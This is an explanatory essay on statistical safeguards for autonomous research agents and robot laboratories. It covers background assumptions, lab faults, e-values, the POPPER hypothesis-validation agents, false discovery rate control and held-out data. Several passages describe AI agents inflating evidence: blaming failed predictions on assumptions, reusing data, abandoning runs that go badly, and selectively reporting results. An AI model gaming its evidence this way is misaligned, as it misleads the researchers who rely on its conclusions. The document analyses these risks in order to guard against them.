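A failed prediction does not always refute the hypothesis, because the prediction also depends on background assumptions, and one of those may be wrong instead. This is called the Duhem–Quine problem, after the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. Quine. If a hypothesis H and an assumption A together imply a result that doesn't occur, at least one of them is false, but the failed prediction alone doesn't show which.

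Gower shows how this applies to the caffeine experiment. The hypothesis was about arginine inside the cell, but the robot could add arginine only to the liquid outside, so the experiment also relied on the claim that adding it there raises the level inside. The mined rule linked *low* arginine to *high* caffeine resistance, but the robot had no direct way to lower arginine. The team instead tested the reverse, which assumes that raising and lowering arginine have opposite effects, but cells that already have plenty of arginine might not respond to more.

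Measuring the level of a supplement inside the cells shows whether a missing effect counts against the hypothesis. Suppose the hypothesis has a 50% chance of being true, the supplement has a 70% chance of accumulating in the cells, and the predicted effect appears only if both happen. If the effect doesn't appear, the probability of the hypothesis falls to 23%. The machine then measures the supplement inside the cells. If the supplement accumulated, the hypothesis is false. Otherwise, the experiment didn't test the hypothesis, and the probability returns to 50%.

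The clearest refutation in the Chalmers study came from lysine. It accumulated in the cells and had a specific effect, but it protected the yeast, whereas the hypothesis was that it would harm them. Arginine also accumulated in the lithium experiment but had little effect, which counts against that hypothesis too. The failed prediction about glutamate and formic acid is weak evidence about the effect of glutamate inside the cell, since there was no clear sign that its level rose.

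A successful prediction can also rest on a wrong explanation. Aminoadipate had the predicted effect on resistance even though its measured level in the cells fell. The supplement may have acted through something the cells turned it into, as Brunnsåker and colleagues suggest for glutamate and spermine. If so, the explanation behind the prediction was wrong.

The measurement of accumulation also had limits. The mass spectrometer analysed the cells only at the end of each experiment, so it could have missed a supplement that the cells absorbed and used up within a few hours. The statistical test for accumulation compared only cultures without the stressor, and cells under stress may absorb less of a supplement.

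For an experiment of this type, the following measurements can show whether a background assumption is to blame.

| Background assumption | How to test it |
|---|---|
| The supplement enters the cells and stays there | Measure it inside the cells at several times, with and without the stressor |
| The stressor works at this dose | Measure growth with the stressor alone |
| The experiment could detect a rescue | Include a compound that is already known to rescue the cells |
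| Raising and lowering the amino acid have opposite effects | Use a strain that makes less of it |
| The supplement itself causes the effect | Use a strain that can't convert it into anything else |
| There are enough replicates | Check whether the confidence interval excludes any effect large enough to matter |

A system can protect any hypothesis by always blaming a failed prediction on one of its assumptions, and a language model can easily generate such explanations. The system should therefore list its assumptions and the tests for them before the experiment. If the assumptions pass their tests, the system must count the failed prediction against the hypothesis.

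Another project from King's group shows how difficult this can be. In *Investigating uncharacterised genes in Saccharomyces cerevisiae using robot scientists*, Bjurström, Gower and colleagues studied YGR067C, one of about 880 yeast genes whose function is unknown. They suspected it regulates genes for respiration when yeast runs out of glucose and switches to consuming ethanol. Gower reports that the team's predictions, derived with three computational methods, only partly agreed with the measurements. Gower mostly blames the models and how the team had encoded the hypothesis in them.

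The team then proposed a narrower hypothesis, that the gene activates ethanol-consuming pathways *before* the switch, and found it consistent with the evidence. This hypothesis may well be right, but if it came from the same data, those data can't independently test it, so it needs a new experiment.

### Faults in robot laboratories

All of this assumes the laboratory followed the plan. Faults that stop the work are the easiest to deal with. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) describes nights at the A-Lab, a robotic materials laboratory in Berkeley, California. When a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out, the experiment halts, and the robots can't always restart it. A graduate student gets an alert, looks through the laboratory's cameras and tries to fix the problem from bed.

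Faults that don't stop the work are more dangerous because the laboratory keeps producing data.

**Drift** is a gradual change in an instrument or its surroundings. Suppose a mass spectrometer steadily loses 20% of its sensitivity during a run, and the robot measures all the untreated samples first. The treated samples will then appear to contain about 10% less of everything. Measuring the samples in random order stops the drift from favouring one group, but it doesn't remove the error. To do that, the laboratory needs to measure an identical reference sample at regular intervals, so that the software can detect any fall in its reading and correct for the drift.

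The Chalmers team did both. About a third of its mass spectrometer measurements (336 of 976) were of reference samples, used to check the machine. Without these checks, the accumulation results would be hard to trust.

Position on a plate can cause similar errors. To guard against this, Adam used Latin squares and the Chalmers system used layout software. A simple check is to fill an entire plate with the same yeast and liquid. Any pattern in the growth must then come from the plate, the robot or the reader.

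Contamination can come from stray microbes or from traces of the previous sample. Wells that contain the growth medium but no yeast should stay clear, so if they turn cloudy, a contaminant is growing. The Chalmers medium contained ampicillin, which kills many bacteria but would not stop a different strain of yeast. To detect another strain, the laboratory could sequence DNA from a few wells at the end of the experiment.

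To check for traces of earlier samples, the team ran pure solvent through the mass spectrometer between blocks of samples. Anything the instrument detected in these blanks was either left over from earlier samples or part of the normal background. The software discarded any substance whose average signal was weaker in the samples than in the blanks.

**Misread instruments** can be harder to notice because the reading may be accurate. The optical reader in the Chalmers study measured the cloudiness of each well, which the software treated as growth. If a supplement reacts with an acid and forms particles, the well turns cloudy without any extra yeast. A well with the same chemicals and no yeast would reveal this. Clumped cells can also distort the reading, so it helps to count the cells in a few wells under a microscope.

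Brunnsåker points out that mass spectrometry can't reliably detect a large share of the substances in a cell, so a system might conclude that a pathway is inactive when the instrument has merely failed to detect its products. Before drawing that conclusion, the laboratory should add a known amount of the product to a sample. If the instrument still doesn't detect it, the failure to detect it in other samples isn't evidence that the pathway is inactive.

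Automatic data cleaning can cause further errors. The Chalmers software removed any well whose growth was too far from the typical value, and reported which wells it had removed. This usually removes wells affected by bubbles or pipetting mistakes. But if a supplement rescues the yeast in only two of ten wells, the same rule might remove both. A system should compare how many wells it removes from each group, and repeat the analysis with every well included.

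The system also needs to apply the same checks to every result. If it looks for faults only when an experiment contradicts its hypothesis, it will discard many faulty plates that went against the hypothesis and keep the faulty plates that supported it. To avoid this, it should set the limits for blanks, reference samples and controls in advance, and decide whether a plate is valid before comparing the treated wells with the untreated ones.

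## Deciding whether one hypothesis has passed its tests

One experiment rarely settles a hypothesis, so an unattended system will usually run several, and it needs a rule for when to stop. If it keeps running experiments until one gives a p-value below 0.05, it will eventually accept almost any false hypothesis.

### Testing until something works

Suppose a nutrient has no effect, and the system runs a new experiment each time the last one finds no significant effect. Each experiment has a 5% chance of a false positive, so the chance of at least one false positive in n experiments is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. If the system instead adds data to the same experiment and tests again, the error rate rises more slowly, because successive tests use mostly the same data.

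| Number of tests | New data each time | One growing experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 10% | 8% |
| 5 | 23% | 14% |
| 10 | 40% | 19% |
| 20 | 64% | 25% |
| 100 | 99% | 37% |

The last column assumes bell-curve measurements that arrive in equal batches.

Optional stopping means testing a batch of data, collecting more if the result isn't significant, and testing again. People did this long before machines did. *Statistical methods for linguistic research* (2016) simulates the practice and finds a false positive rate of about 15%. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) points out that the rate approaches 100% if the experimenter can keep collecting data indefinitely.

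A researcher who plans exactly five tests can correct for the added risk of a false positive, for example by requiring a p-value below 0.01 in each. When an AI agent designs each test after seeing the last result, the number of tests isn't fixed in advance, so the agent needs a measure of evidence that stays valid whenever it stops testing.

### Evidence as winnings

An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It is easiest to understand as a gambler's money.

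In the paired-well experiment from the beginning, a robot adds a nutrient to one well of each pair. A gambler starts with 1 unit of money and, before each pair, bets 60% of the current total at even odds that the nutrient will win. A win multiplies the money by 1.6 and a loss multiplies it by 0.4. If the nutrient is useless, each pair is a fair coin toss, so the average multiplier is (1.6 + 0.4)/2 = 1 and the gambler can't profit on average. If the nutrient usually wins, the money tends to grow. The amount of money the gambler has at any point is an e-value.

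With ten wins in 12 pairs, the e-value is 1.6¹⁰ × 0.4² ≈ 17.6.

The multiplication is valid because each bet is fair whatever happened before it. A gambler who has 5 units and places a fair bet still has 5 on average afterwards. P-values can't be multiplied this way. Two independent p-values of 0.2 multiply to 0.04, but if both null hypotheses are true, the product will be that small about 17% of the time.

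The gambler may stop at any time because someone betting on useless nutrients has at most a 5% chance of ever turning 1 unit into 20, however long they play. Suppose 1,000 gamblers each start with 1 unit, bet on useless nutrients, and walk away on reaching 20 units. Since every bet is fair, they end with at most 1,000 units between them on average, so on average at most 50 of them can have 20 units. In general, if the permitted error rate is α, the system may reject the null hypothesis as soon as the e-value reaches 1/α, which is 20 for an error rate of 5% and 10 for 10%.

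This result is known as Ville's inequality, and the textbook *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (2024) covers it in detail. *Interactive rank testing by betting* (2020) notes that a gambler who planned a fixed number of rounds may later add more without correction.

The e-value test has less power than the ordinary test. Ten wins in 12 pairs gave a p-value of 0.019, which passes the ordinary test, but an e-value of 17.6, which is below the required 20. If the nutrient really wins 80% of pairs, the gambler reaches 20 within 12 pairs only 40% of the time, while the ordinary test passes 56% of the time. With 24 pairs, the figures are 79% and 91%. However, the gambler can keep adding pairs until reaching 20, which takes 17.5 pairs on average at that win rate.

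*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) notes that the size of this drawback depends partly on how well the bet matches the true effect. If the nutrient wins 80% of pairs, the ideal bet is 60% of the gambler's money on each pair. If it wins only 60%, the ideal bet is 20%, and a gambler who still bets 60% will tend to go broke even though the nutrient works.

### How POPPER works

*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes POPPER, a system of language-model agents that applies this rule to hypotheses in ordinary language, such as "gene A regulates the production of protein B". The system is named after the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that evidence can refute a hypothesis but never prove it.

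The name POPPER is slightly misleading, because the system tries to refute the null hypothesis. If the tests don't produce enough evidence against the null hypothesis, the system's final summary labels the main hypothesis false, but this only means the hypothesis hasn't passed its tests.

The user supplies a hypothesis and a permitted error rate. POPPER then repeats the following steps.

1. **Design.** One agent proposes a measurable consequence of the hypothesis, called a sub-hypothesis, with its own null hypothesis and a plan for testing it. The agent criticises and revises its proposal before submitting it. It sees the column names of the available tables, brief descriptions or example rows, and the earlier p-values, but it can't analyse the data.
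2. **Relevance check.** Another call to the language model scores how closely the test bears on the main hypothesis, from 0.1 to 1. In the published runs, tests that scored 0.8 went ahead and tests that scored 0.6 went back to the design agent.
3. **Execution.** A second agent writes and runs Python code, fixes errors, chooses a statistical test and returns a p-value.
4. **Conversion.** A formula turns the p-value into an e-value, and POPPER multiplies it by the e-values from earlier rounds.
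5. **Stopping.** If the product reaches 1/α, POPPER accepts the hypothesis. Otherwise it designs another test, up to a maximum of three or five in the main experiments.

The conversion formula is

e = κ × p^(κ − 1)

where κ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer fixes in advance. With κ = 0.5, which matches the published calculations, this becomes e = 0.5/√p. If the null hypothesis is true and the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average of 0.5/√p is exactly 1, as the definition of an e-value requires.

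A p-value of 0.25 leaves the total unchanged, and a larger one reduces it. A p-value of 0.05 multiplies the total by only 2.2. A hypothesis needs a p-value of 0.0025 or less to pass in a single round at a permitted error of 10%.

The formula is versatile but loses some of the evidence. For ten wins in 12 pairs it gives 3.6, while the gambler's tailored bet gave 17.6. But a tailored bet requires a statistical model of each experiment, and POPPER has to handle whatever test its agent invents. In *POPPER*, a set of slides on the system, Jin (2025) says that language models at the time were good at computing p-values but not at producing e-values directly.

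### A worked example: ZAP70

One published run tested the hypothesis that the gene ZAP70 regulates production of interleukin-2 (IL-2), a protein that immune cells use as a signal. The permitted error was 10%, so the threshold was 10.

| Round | Test | p-value | e-value | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does the ZAP70 protein bind to proteins in the IL-2 pathway? | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Does ZAP70 activity rise and fall with that of IL-2 pathway genes across tissues? | 0.0088 | 5.3 | 2.67 |
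| 3 | Do variants that alter ZAP70 activity also alter the pathway's? | None | See below | See below |
| 4 | Do rare variants of ZAP70 go with immune traits related to IL-2? | 0.00047 | 23 | 30.78 (published) |

The three p-values give 0.5 × 5.3 × 23, or about 61.5, which is twice the published total. The difference disappears if POPPER also multiplied the total by 0.5 for the third round, as though its p-value had been 1. Huang and colleagues write that the system records a failed experiment and moves on, which suggests that the total stays the same. But in their log for another gene, LCP2, POPPER applied the same factor of 0.5 for a test that the agent couldn't run.

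The ZAP70 hypothesis passes whether we count failed rounds against it or ignore them, but counting them is safer. Ignoring a failed round is harmless if the plan could never have worked, for instance because the data don't exist. However, Huang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that ignoring one can invalidate the e-value if the failure is related to the result. For example, an agent might give up more readily on code that produces a disappointing p-value.

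The penalty does reduce statistical power. In the LCP2 run, the agent printed a list of genes, but the software showed only the first three and last three names. The agent concluded that LCP2 and IL-2 were missing from the table and entered a p-value of 1, which halved the evidence without good reason. The hypothesis still passed after four rounds.

### Three assumptions

A theorem guarantees that POPPER accepts a false hypothesis with probability at most α if three assumptions hold. Huang and colleagues stress that an arbitrary language model won't naturally meet these assumptions, so most of POPPER's components exist to enforce them.

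**Each sub-hypothesis must be one that would be false if the main hypothesis were false.** Otherwise a test can detect a real effect that has nothing to do with the main hypothesis. For example, the main hypothesis might be that a certain gene regulates IL-2, which comes mainly from T cells, a type of immune cell. The activity of any gene that is active mainly in T cells will tend to rise and fall with IL-2 across tissues, even if the gene doesn't regulate IL-2. A correlation test could therefore give a tiny, correctly calculated p-value for a gene that has no influence on IL-2.

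The relevance check is meant to catch such tests, but it relies on a language model's rating. Three members of the team rated a sample of 90 proposals on the same scale and considered 77% strongly relevant, while the checker passed about 85%. The checker also scored a correlation test like the one just described at 0.8, with the caveat that correlation doesn't prove regulation.

**Each e-value must be fair given everything the system has already seen.** Jin's slides simplify part of this requirement to "Data is not reused." The system must also choose each data set without looking at its contents, and the execution agent must choose a valid statistical test and run it correctly.

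One of the paper's own examples, about the gene GRAP2, breaks the rule about reuse because all four tests used the same table of gene activity.

| Round | Test | p-value | e-value | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correlation between GRAP2 and IL-2 across tissues | 0.031 | 2.84 | 2.84 |
| 2 | Whether tissues without GRAP2 activity also lack IL-2 activity | 0.183 | 1.17 | 3.32 |
| 3 | The correlation after adjusting for a gene active in all tissues | 0.028 | 2.99 | 9.91 |
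| 4 | The correlation compared with those of 500 random genes | 0.056 | 2.11 | 20.94 |

Three of the four tests measured essentially the same correlation. If the two genes were correlated by chance in these tissues, all three p-values would be small, and multiplying their e-values would count one coincidence three times. The first test alone gives an e-value of 2.84, far below the threshold of 10. If the team had fixed all four tests in advance, it could have averaged their e-values, which is valid even when the data overlap, but the average is only 2.3. The experiment that the team used to check POPPER's answers found that GRAP2 does affect IL-2, so POPPER's conclusion was correct even though its evidence didn't justify it.

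The design agent approved each of these tests as "not redundant" because it compared their methods and ignored the overlap in their data. A program could enforce the rule more reliably by locking a table once a test has used it.

Language models can also break this assumption through their training. If a model's training text described the results in a data set, the model can propose tests that are already known to succeed on it. Huang and colleagues recommend using data that are unlikely to have been in the training text, which is hard with famous public databases. General biological knowledge from other sources is not a problem, because it was not derived from the data under test.

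**The decision to stop must depend only on the results so far.** POPPER's rule meets this requirement, but the person running it can still break it by abandoning a run that is going badly and starting again with a total of 1. If each run has a 10% chance of accepting a false hypothesis, ten runs on fresh data have a 65% chance of accepting it at least once. Every restart therefore has to continue from the old total.

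### Results

The team tested POPPER on two collections. DiscoveryBench has 86 hypotheses, each with relevant data, from published research in six fields, including sociology and economics. The other concerns genes that may regulate the immune signals IL-2 or interferon-gamma, and has 22 tables with about 85 million rows. Its answer key came from an experiment that raised or lowered the activity of genes across the genome.

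The team created false hypotheses by shuffling columns of the data, which removes real associations. The permitted error rate was 10%, and the main language model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| System | False positives, DiscoveryBench | False positives, IL-2 | False positives, interferon-gamma | Power across the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10.3% | 8.2% | 8.5% | 58–64% |
| POPPER without the relevance check | 13.4% | 34.0% | 30.0% | 61–90% |
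| POPPER with Fisher's method instead of e-values | 31.1% | 26.4% | 17.3% | 65–80% |
| A coding agent alone | 7.8% | 0% | 0% | 1–38% |

Fisher's method, a standard way of combining p-values, fails here because the number of tests isn't fixed and the tests may not be independent.

POPPER's error rates are close to the limit. The 10.3% rate is slightly above it, but well within the variation between runs. POPPER finds far more true hypotheses than the coding agent alone, but it still misses about four in ten true hypotheses.

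Replacing the language model changed POPPER's results substantially. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model, POPPER accepted 78% of the false hypotheses about IL-2. The formula and threshold were the same, but the inputs no longer met the formula's assumptions. With OpenAI's o1, the error rate on the same task fell to 3.1%, but power also fell, to 34%.

The shuffling also makes the test easier than real use because it breaks the association between IL-2 and genes that accompany it without regulating it. The error rates therefore don't measure how often POPPER would mistake such a gene for a regulator. A harder test would leave the data intact and use genes that are active in T cells but known not to affect IL-2.

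Huang and colleagues compared POPPER with nine computational biologists and bioinformaticians, who each received two hypotheses about IL-2. POPPER finished 9.7 times faster and ran 2.5 times as many statistical tests. Both sides recognised six of the nine true hypotheses. On the nine false ones, one side made one false positive and the other made two. These numbers are too small to show that the two are equally accurate, because with one error in nine, the true error rate could be anywhere from under 1% to 48%. Two of the nine participants also described themselves as beginners in analysing genetic data.

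The team then examined 128 failed runs, using o1 to sort them by cause and checking a sample by hand.

- In 36%, the agent misinterpreted a p-value or missed important context.
- In 28%, the tests were too weak or badly chosen to settle the question.
- In 17%, a sub-hypothesis didn't follow from the main hypothesis.
- In 9%, the agent carried out the test incorrectly.
- In 7%, it couldn't find the relevant data.

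The sorting found only one case of invented content and no deliberate selection of results, two problems that matter more in other research agents.

Several of these errors combined to produce a false positive about the gene RAB39A. The design agent sensibly proposed testing whether genetic variants near RAB39A affect immune traits related to IL-2. The execution agent instead looked up variants that affect the activity of RAB39A in neutrophils, another type of immune cell. It found a strong association and converted its score into a tiny p-value, which POPPER counted as evidence about IL-2.

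### Have newer models solved the problem?

All the models in the POPPER study date from 2024. Newer models write much better code, but recent evidence suggests they still have difficulty choosing the right statistical test.

*Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu et al., 2026) introduces a benchmark of 425 tasks from economics, biology and medicine. Each task supplies a question and a data set, and the agent must choose a method, compute a p-value and decide whether to reject the null hypothesis. On the easier tasks, GPT-5.4 (March 2026) made the right decision 92.9% of the time. On the harder ones, which involve specialised methods or problems such as outliers, it was right 58.3% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. It reached the right decision with an accurate p-value only 30.5% of the time.

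For POPPER, the accuracy of the p-value matters as much as the decision, because the p-value determines the size of the e-value. The benchmark counts a p-value as accurate if its position on a bell curve is within half a standard deviation of the correct p-value's position. An error just inside this limit can nearly double the e-value. For example, it could change a p-value from 0.046 to about 0.012, which would raise the e-value from 2.3 to nearly 4.5.

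In one task, GPT-5.4 had to test whether tumours with more mutations also contain a higher proportion of cancer cells. A few tumours with extreme values made the relationship look strong. GPT-5.4 identified them but fitted a straight line anyway and reported a significant result. A rank-based test, which limits the influence of extreme values, found no significant relationship.

Miao and colleagues also trained a small model for hypothesis testing, rewarding it for accurate p-values on simulated data. It did slightly better than GPT-5.4 on the hard tasks, making the correct decision on 65.8% of them and also giving an accurate p-value on 33.0%. The scores probably understate what the agents can do, since some tasks have several defensible methods and the benchmark accepts only p-values close to the reference answer. Still, they leave little reason to assume that a newer model will automatically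 satisfy POPPER's second assumption.

Sequential testing also has other uses, such as making the software that judges an agent's work more reliable (*E-valuator*, 2025).

In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) argue that an agent analysing existing data can produce endless plausible analyses, and that readers never see the ones that would have counted against the claim. They also argue that a significant result from one data set doesn't verify a claim, and they want agents to spend their effort looking for ways it could fail.

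POPPER partly answers this, because it counts unsuccessful tests against the hypothesis in its total. But its design agent looks for consequences that would support the hypothesis if they were true. To meet Fa and Culjak's standard, it would also have to find and test rival explanations, such as GRAP2 and IL-2 merely being active in the same cells.

### What the guarantee leaves out

POPPER's guarantee covers only errors due to chance, and only when the three assumptions hold. For example, the Adam robot found a real effect on growth when it tested the yeast gene BCY1, but its explanation of the effect was probably wrong. Adam's p-value was below 0.0001, which POPPER's formula would turn into an e-value of at least 50, so the hypothesis would still have passed at a permitted error of 2%.

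Biased data cause a similar problem. Treated yeast could grow faster only because they sit in a warm corner of the plate. Two such experiments with p-values of 0.01 would still give an e-value of 5 × 5 = 25, which passes at the 5% level. Repeating the experiment with the same layout would strengthen the false conclusion. New data help if they come from an experiment without this fault.

Passing also doesn't show how large an effect is. With enough data, a nutrient that speeds up growth by a tenth of a percent will reach any threshold. The chance that an accepted hypothesis is true depends on how many of the tested hypotheses were true to begin with, so a permitted error of 10% doesn't mean that chance is 90%. Controlling the false discovery rate addresses this problem.

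A hypothesis that fails to pass may still be true. In POPPER's tests, about four in ten true hypotheses failed. A low e-value can mean that there is no effect, the tests were weak, or the bet was a poor match for the effect. To conclude that an effect is absent or negligible, the system needs a different tool, such as a confidence sequence, which *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* describes as a range for the effect size that remains valid at every sample size. The system can keep collecting data until the whole range lies below the smallest effect that would matter, and only then report that the nutrient doesn't usefully speed up growth.

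## Controlling errors across thousands of hypotheses

Even if a system can test one hypothesis properly, its false findings can outnumber its true ones when it tests a thousand more, as in the AutoDiscovery example.

### How many findings are false

Suppose a system generates 1,000 hypotheses, of which 50 are true, and tests each one with 80% power and a 5% false positive rate. It will find about 40 of the 50 true hypotheses. It will also accept about 48 of the 950 false ones. More than half of its 88 findings will be wrong, even though every test worked as intended.

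The result depends heavily on the base rate, the share of hypotheses that are true to begin with.

| Generator of hypotheses | True hypotheses in 1,000 | True findings | False findings | Share of findings that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 200 | 160 | 40 | 20% |
| As above | 50 | 40 | 48 | 54% |
| Worse | 10 | 8 | 50 | 86% |

Power matters too. With 20% power, the middle generator would give 10 true findings and 48 false ones.

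Nobody knows the base rate in advance, but the p-values allow a rough estimate. If a null hypothesis is true, its p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so about half of these p-values exceed 0.5. Real effects rarely produce p-values that large. If 476 of the 1,000 p-values exceed 0.5, about twice that many hypotheses, or 952, are probably false.

A stricter threshold removes true findings as well as false ones. If the measurements follow a bell curve, lowering the threshold from 0.05 to 0.001 would cut the power from 80% to about 31%, leaving 16 true findings and one false one. The 88 findings could instead be tested again on new data. Since 46% of them are true, retesting with the original power and threshold would leave 32 true findings and about two false ones. That takes 88 more experiments but keeps twice as many true findings as the stricter threshold.

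### Correcting a finished list

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. For ten tests at 5%, a result counts as significant only if its p-value is 0.005 or less. This limits the chance of any false positive among the ten to 5%, however the tests depend on one another, because ten chances of 0.5% can't add up to more than 5%.

That is stricter than most searches need. A laboratory with 40 findings to follow up can usually tolerate two false ones, so it can control the false discovery rate instead. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) defines this rate as the average of V / max(R, 1), where R is the number of findings and V is the number of false ones.

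The standard method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, from 1995. For m tests and a false discovery rate of 5%:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the k-th smallest with 0.05 × k/m.
3. Find the largest k that passes, and accept that hypothesis along with every hypothesis that has a smaller p-value.

Here are both corrections applied to ten p-values.

| k | p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold | No correction | Benjamini–Hochberg | Bonferroni |
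|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.010 | Accept | Accept | – |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.015 | Accept | Accept | – |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | Accept | Accept | – |
| 5 | 0.041 | 0.025 | Accept | – | – |
| 6 | 0.09 | 0.030 | – | – | – |

The other four p-values (0.22, 0.41, 0.63 and 0.88) fail everywhere. Using no correction gives five findings, Benjamini–Hochberg four and Bonferroni one.

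If all ten hypotheses were false, about 10 × 0.019 = 0.19 of them would, on average, have p-values of 0.019 or less. Four do, so the estimated share of false findings is 0.19/4, or just under 5%. Raising the cutoff to 0.041 would include a fifth finding and raise the estimate to 0.41/5, or about 8%.

For the 1,000 hypotheses described at the start, Benjamini–Hochberg would produce about 14 true findings and fewer than one false finding, while Bonferroni would produce about five true findings.

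The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee holds if the tests are independent or positively dependent, which roughly means that a small p-value in one test never makes small ones elsewhere less likely. A 2001 version by Benjamini and Yekutieli allows any dependence, but for m tests it divides the thresholds by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m. For ten tests the divisor is 2.93, and only the first hypothesis would pass.

The guarantee is also an average over many lists. In an extreme case, a system compares 1,000 useless drugs with the same control sample, and chance variation in that sample determines every result, so all 1,000 p-values are the same. In 19 runs out of 20 the system finds nothing, and in the other it reports 1,000 false discoveries, which still gives a false discovery rate of 5%.

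### When hypotheses never stop arriving

Benjamini–Hochberg needs the complete list of p-values, but an unattended system often has to decide about one hypothesis before it can form the next. The system could reserve half of the 5% error allowance for the first test, a quarter for the second, and so on. By the tenth test, the threshold would be about 0.00005.

Alpha-investing, which Foster and Stine proposed in 2008, treats the permitted error as a budget that discoveries replenish. The budget starts at 0.05. A test at threshold a adds 0.05 to the budget if it yields a discovery and subtracts a/(1 − a) if it doesn't. The system may choose any threshold for which a/(1 − a) is no more than the remaining budget.

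Suppose it always risks half of its budget, and the ten p-values arrive in the order 0.41, 0.008, 0.63, 0.001, 0.22, 0.019, 0.88, 0.012, 0.09, 0.041. The first four tests go as follows.

| Test | Budget before | Threshold | p-value | Discovery? | Budget after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.024 | 0.41 | No | 0.025 |
| 2 | 0.025 | 0.012 | 0.008 | Yes | 0.075 |
| 3 | 0.075 | 0.036 | 0.63 | No | 0.038 |
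| 4 | 0.038 | 0.018 | 0.001 | Yes | 0.088 |

The remaining six tests add two more discoveries, for the same four as Benjamini–Hochberg.

The order matters a great deal, though. If the p-values arrive from largest to smallest, the budget keeps halving and the system accepts none of them, not even the 0.001. If they arrive from smallest to largest, it accepts six, including the 0.09, because five early discoveries have raised the threshold to 0.13. A system could therefore build up its budget by confirming well-known facts, then use it to test speculative claims. The overall error rate would still look fine, but the false findings would be concentrated among the new claims. It is safer to keep established facts out of the stream.

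Alpha-investing limits the average number of false findings to 5% of one more than the average number of findings, which is similar to controlling the false discovery rate but not identical. Later methods control the false discovery rate itself. One of them, LORD, keeps the sum of all thresholds used, divided by the number of discoveries, at or below 5%. After 100 tests at a threshold of 0.001 and two discoveries, that figure is 0.1/2 = 5%, so the system can't add to the sum until it makes another discovery.

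SAFFRON uses large p-values to estimate how many hypotheses are false, as in the base-rate estimate above. It might count only tests with p-values above 0.5, but count each one twice. If 30 of the 100 tests had such p-values, the total would be 30 × 0.001 × 2 = 0.06, or 3% per discovery, so the system could continue. The advantage disappears if nearly all the hypotheses are false, because about half of the p-values will then exceed 0.5.

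AI researchers already use these methods. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) applies SAFFRON to a growing list of hypotheses about how an intervention has changed a model's behaviour. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* builds online control into the software architecture, which is better than relying on an agent to apply it.

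### Tests that share data

Online rules of this kind guarantee error control only when the p-values are independent or positively dependent, and *e-GAI* (2025) notes that this is rarely the case in practice. There is little reason to expect p-values to meet this condition when an agent tests hundreds of hypotheses on one data set.

E-values avoid the problem. In the e-value version of Benjamini–Hochberg, the system sorts the e-values from its m tests from largest to smallest, finds the largest k for which the k-th e-value is at least m/(0.05 × k), and accepts the hypotheses with the k largest e-values. With ten tests, the required values are 200, 100, 67, 50, 40 and so on. If the five largest e-values are 260, 120, 70, 45 and 8, the system accepts three hypotheses.

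*A General Stability Approach to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) gives the short proof. If the system tests m hypotheses and accepts k, each accepted hypothesis has an e-value of at least m/(0.05 × k). Each false finding adds 1/k to the share of false findings, and 1/k is therefore at most its e-value times 0.05/m. The average e-value of a false hypothesis is at most 1, and there are at most m of them, so the average share can't exceed 5%. The proof only adds averages, so it holds however the tests are related.

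This protection can reduce statistical power. POPPER's formula converts a p-value of 0.001 into an e-value of 15.8, far below the required 200, so none of the ten hypotheses above would pass. The method works much better with e-values designed for the particular experiment.

*Online multiple testing with e-values* (2023) extends the approach to endless streams of hypotheses. The system divides its 5% among future tests in advance, then multiplies each test's share by one more than the number of discoveries so far. If the tenth test has a 1% share and there have been three discoveries, its threshold is 0.05 × 0.01 × 4 = 0.002, so the test needs an e-value of at least 1 / 0.002 = 500.

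### Why held-out data wear out

All of these corrections assume that the hypothesis did not come from the data used to test it. Held-out data satisfy this assumption at first, but each test result reveals something about them that can influence later hypotheses.

Suppose a hospital holds back the records of 1,000 patients, half of whom relapsed. An AI system never sees these records, but it can submit any rule for predicting relapse and receive the rule's accuracy on them. The system submits 500 rules that guess at random, reverses every rule that scores below 50%, and combines all 500 in a majority vote. The vote will be right for about 71% of the held-back patients but only 50% of new ones.

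Even a few answers from the data can lead to overfitting. Ten yes-or-no answers could lead a system to any of 1,024 hypotheses, so a safe Bonferroni correction would divide the significance threshold by 1,024 instead of 10. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) note in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* that this kind of overfitting can occur even when no single step looks unsound. Research agents constantly run an analysis, look at the result and revise.

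Dwork and colleagues (2015) proposed a remedy in *The reusable holdout*. The system never queries the held-out data directly. A separate program checks each rule on both the training data and the held-out data:

- If the two scores are close, the program returns the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out patients.
- If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out score with a little random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the hospital must collect new held-out data.

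The program also adds noise to the threshold, so that the system can't work out the exact scores by probing it.

With 1,000 training patients and a threshold of eight percentage points, the program would nearly always return the training scores of the 500 random rules. The system would reverse the rules that did badly in training. The resulting vote would score about 71% on the training patients but only about 50% on the held-out patients, so the program would report roughly 50% and expose the failure.

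The amount of held-out data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions, but it grows faster with the number of times the training data give a misleading result. Small data sets remain a problem. With 1,000 patients in each set, the two scores often differ by three or four points by chance, so the threshold has to be fairly high and the program would miss a five-point exaggeration.

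### Choices that nobody counts

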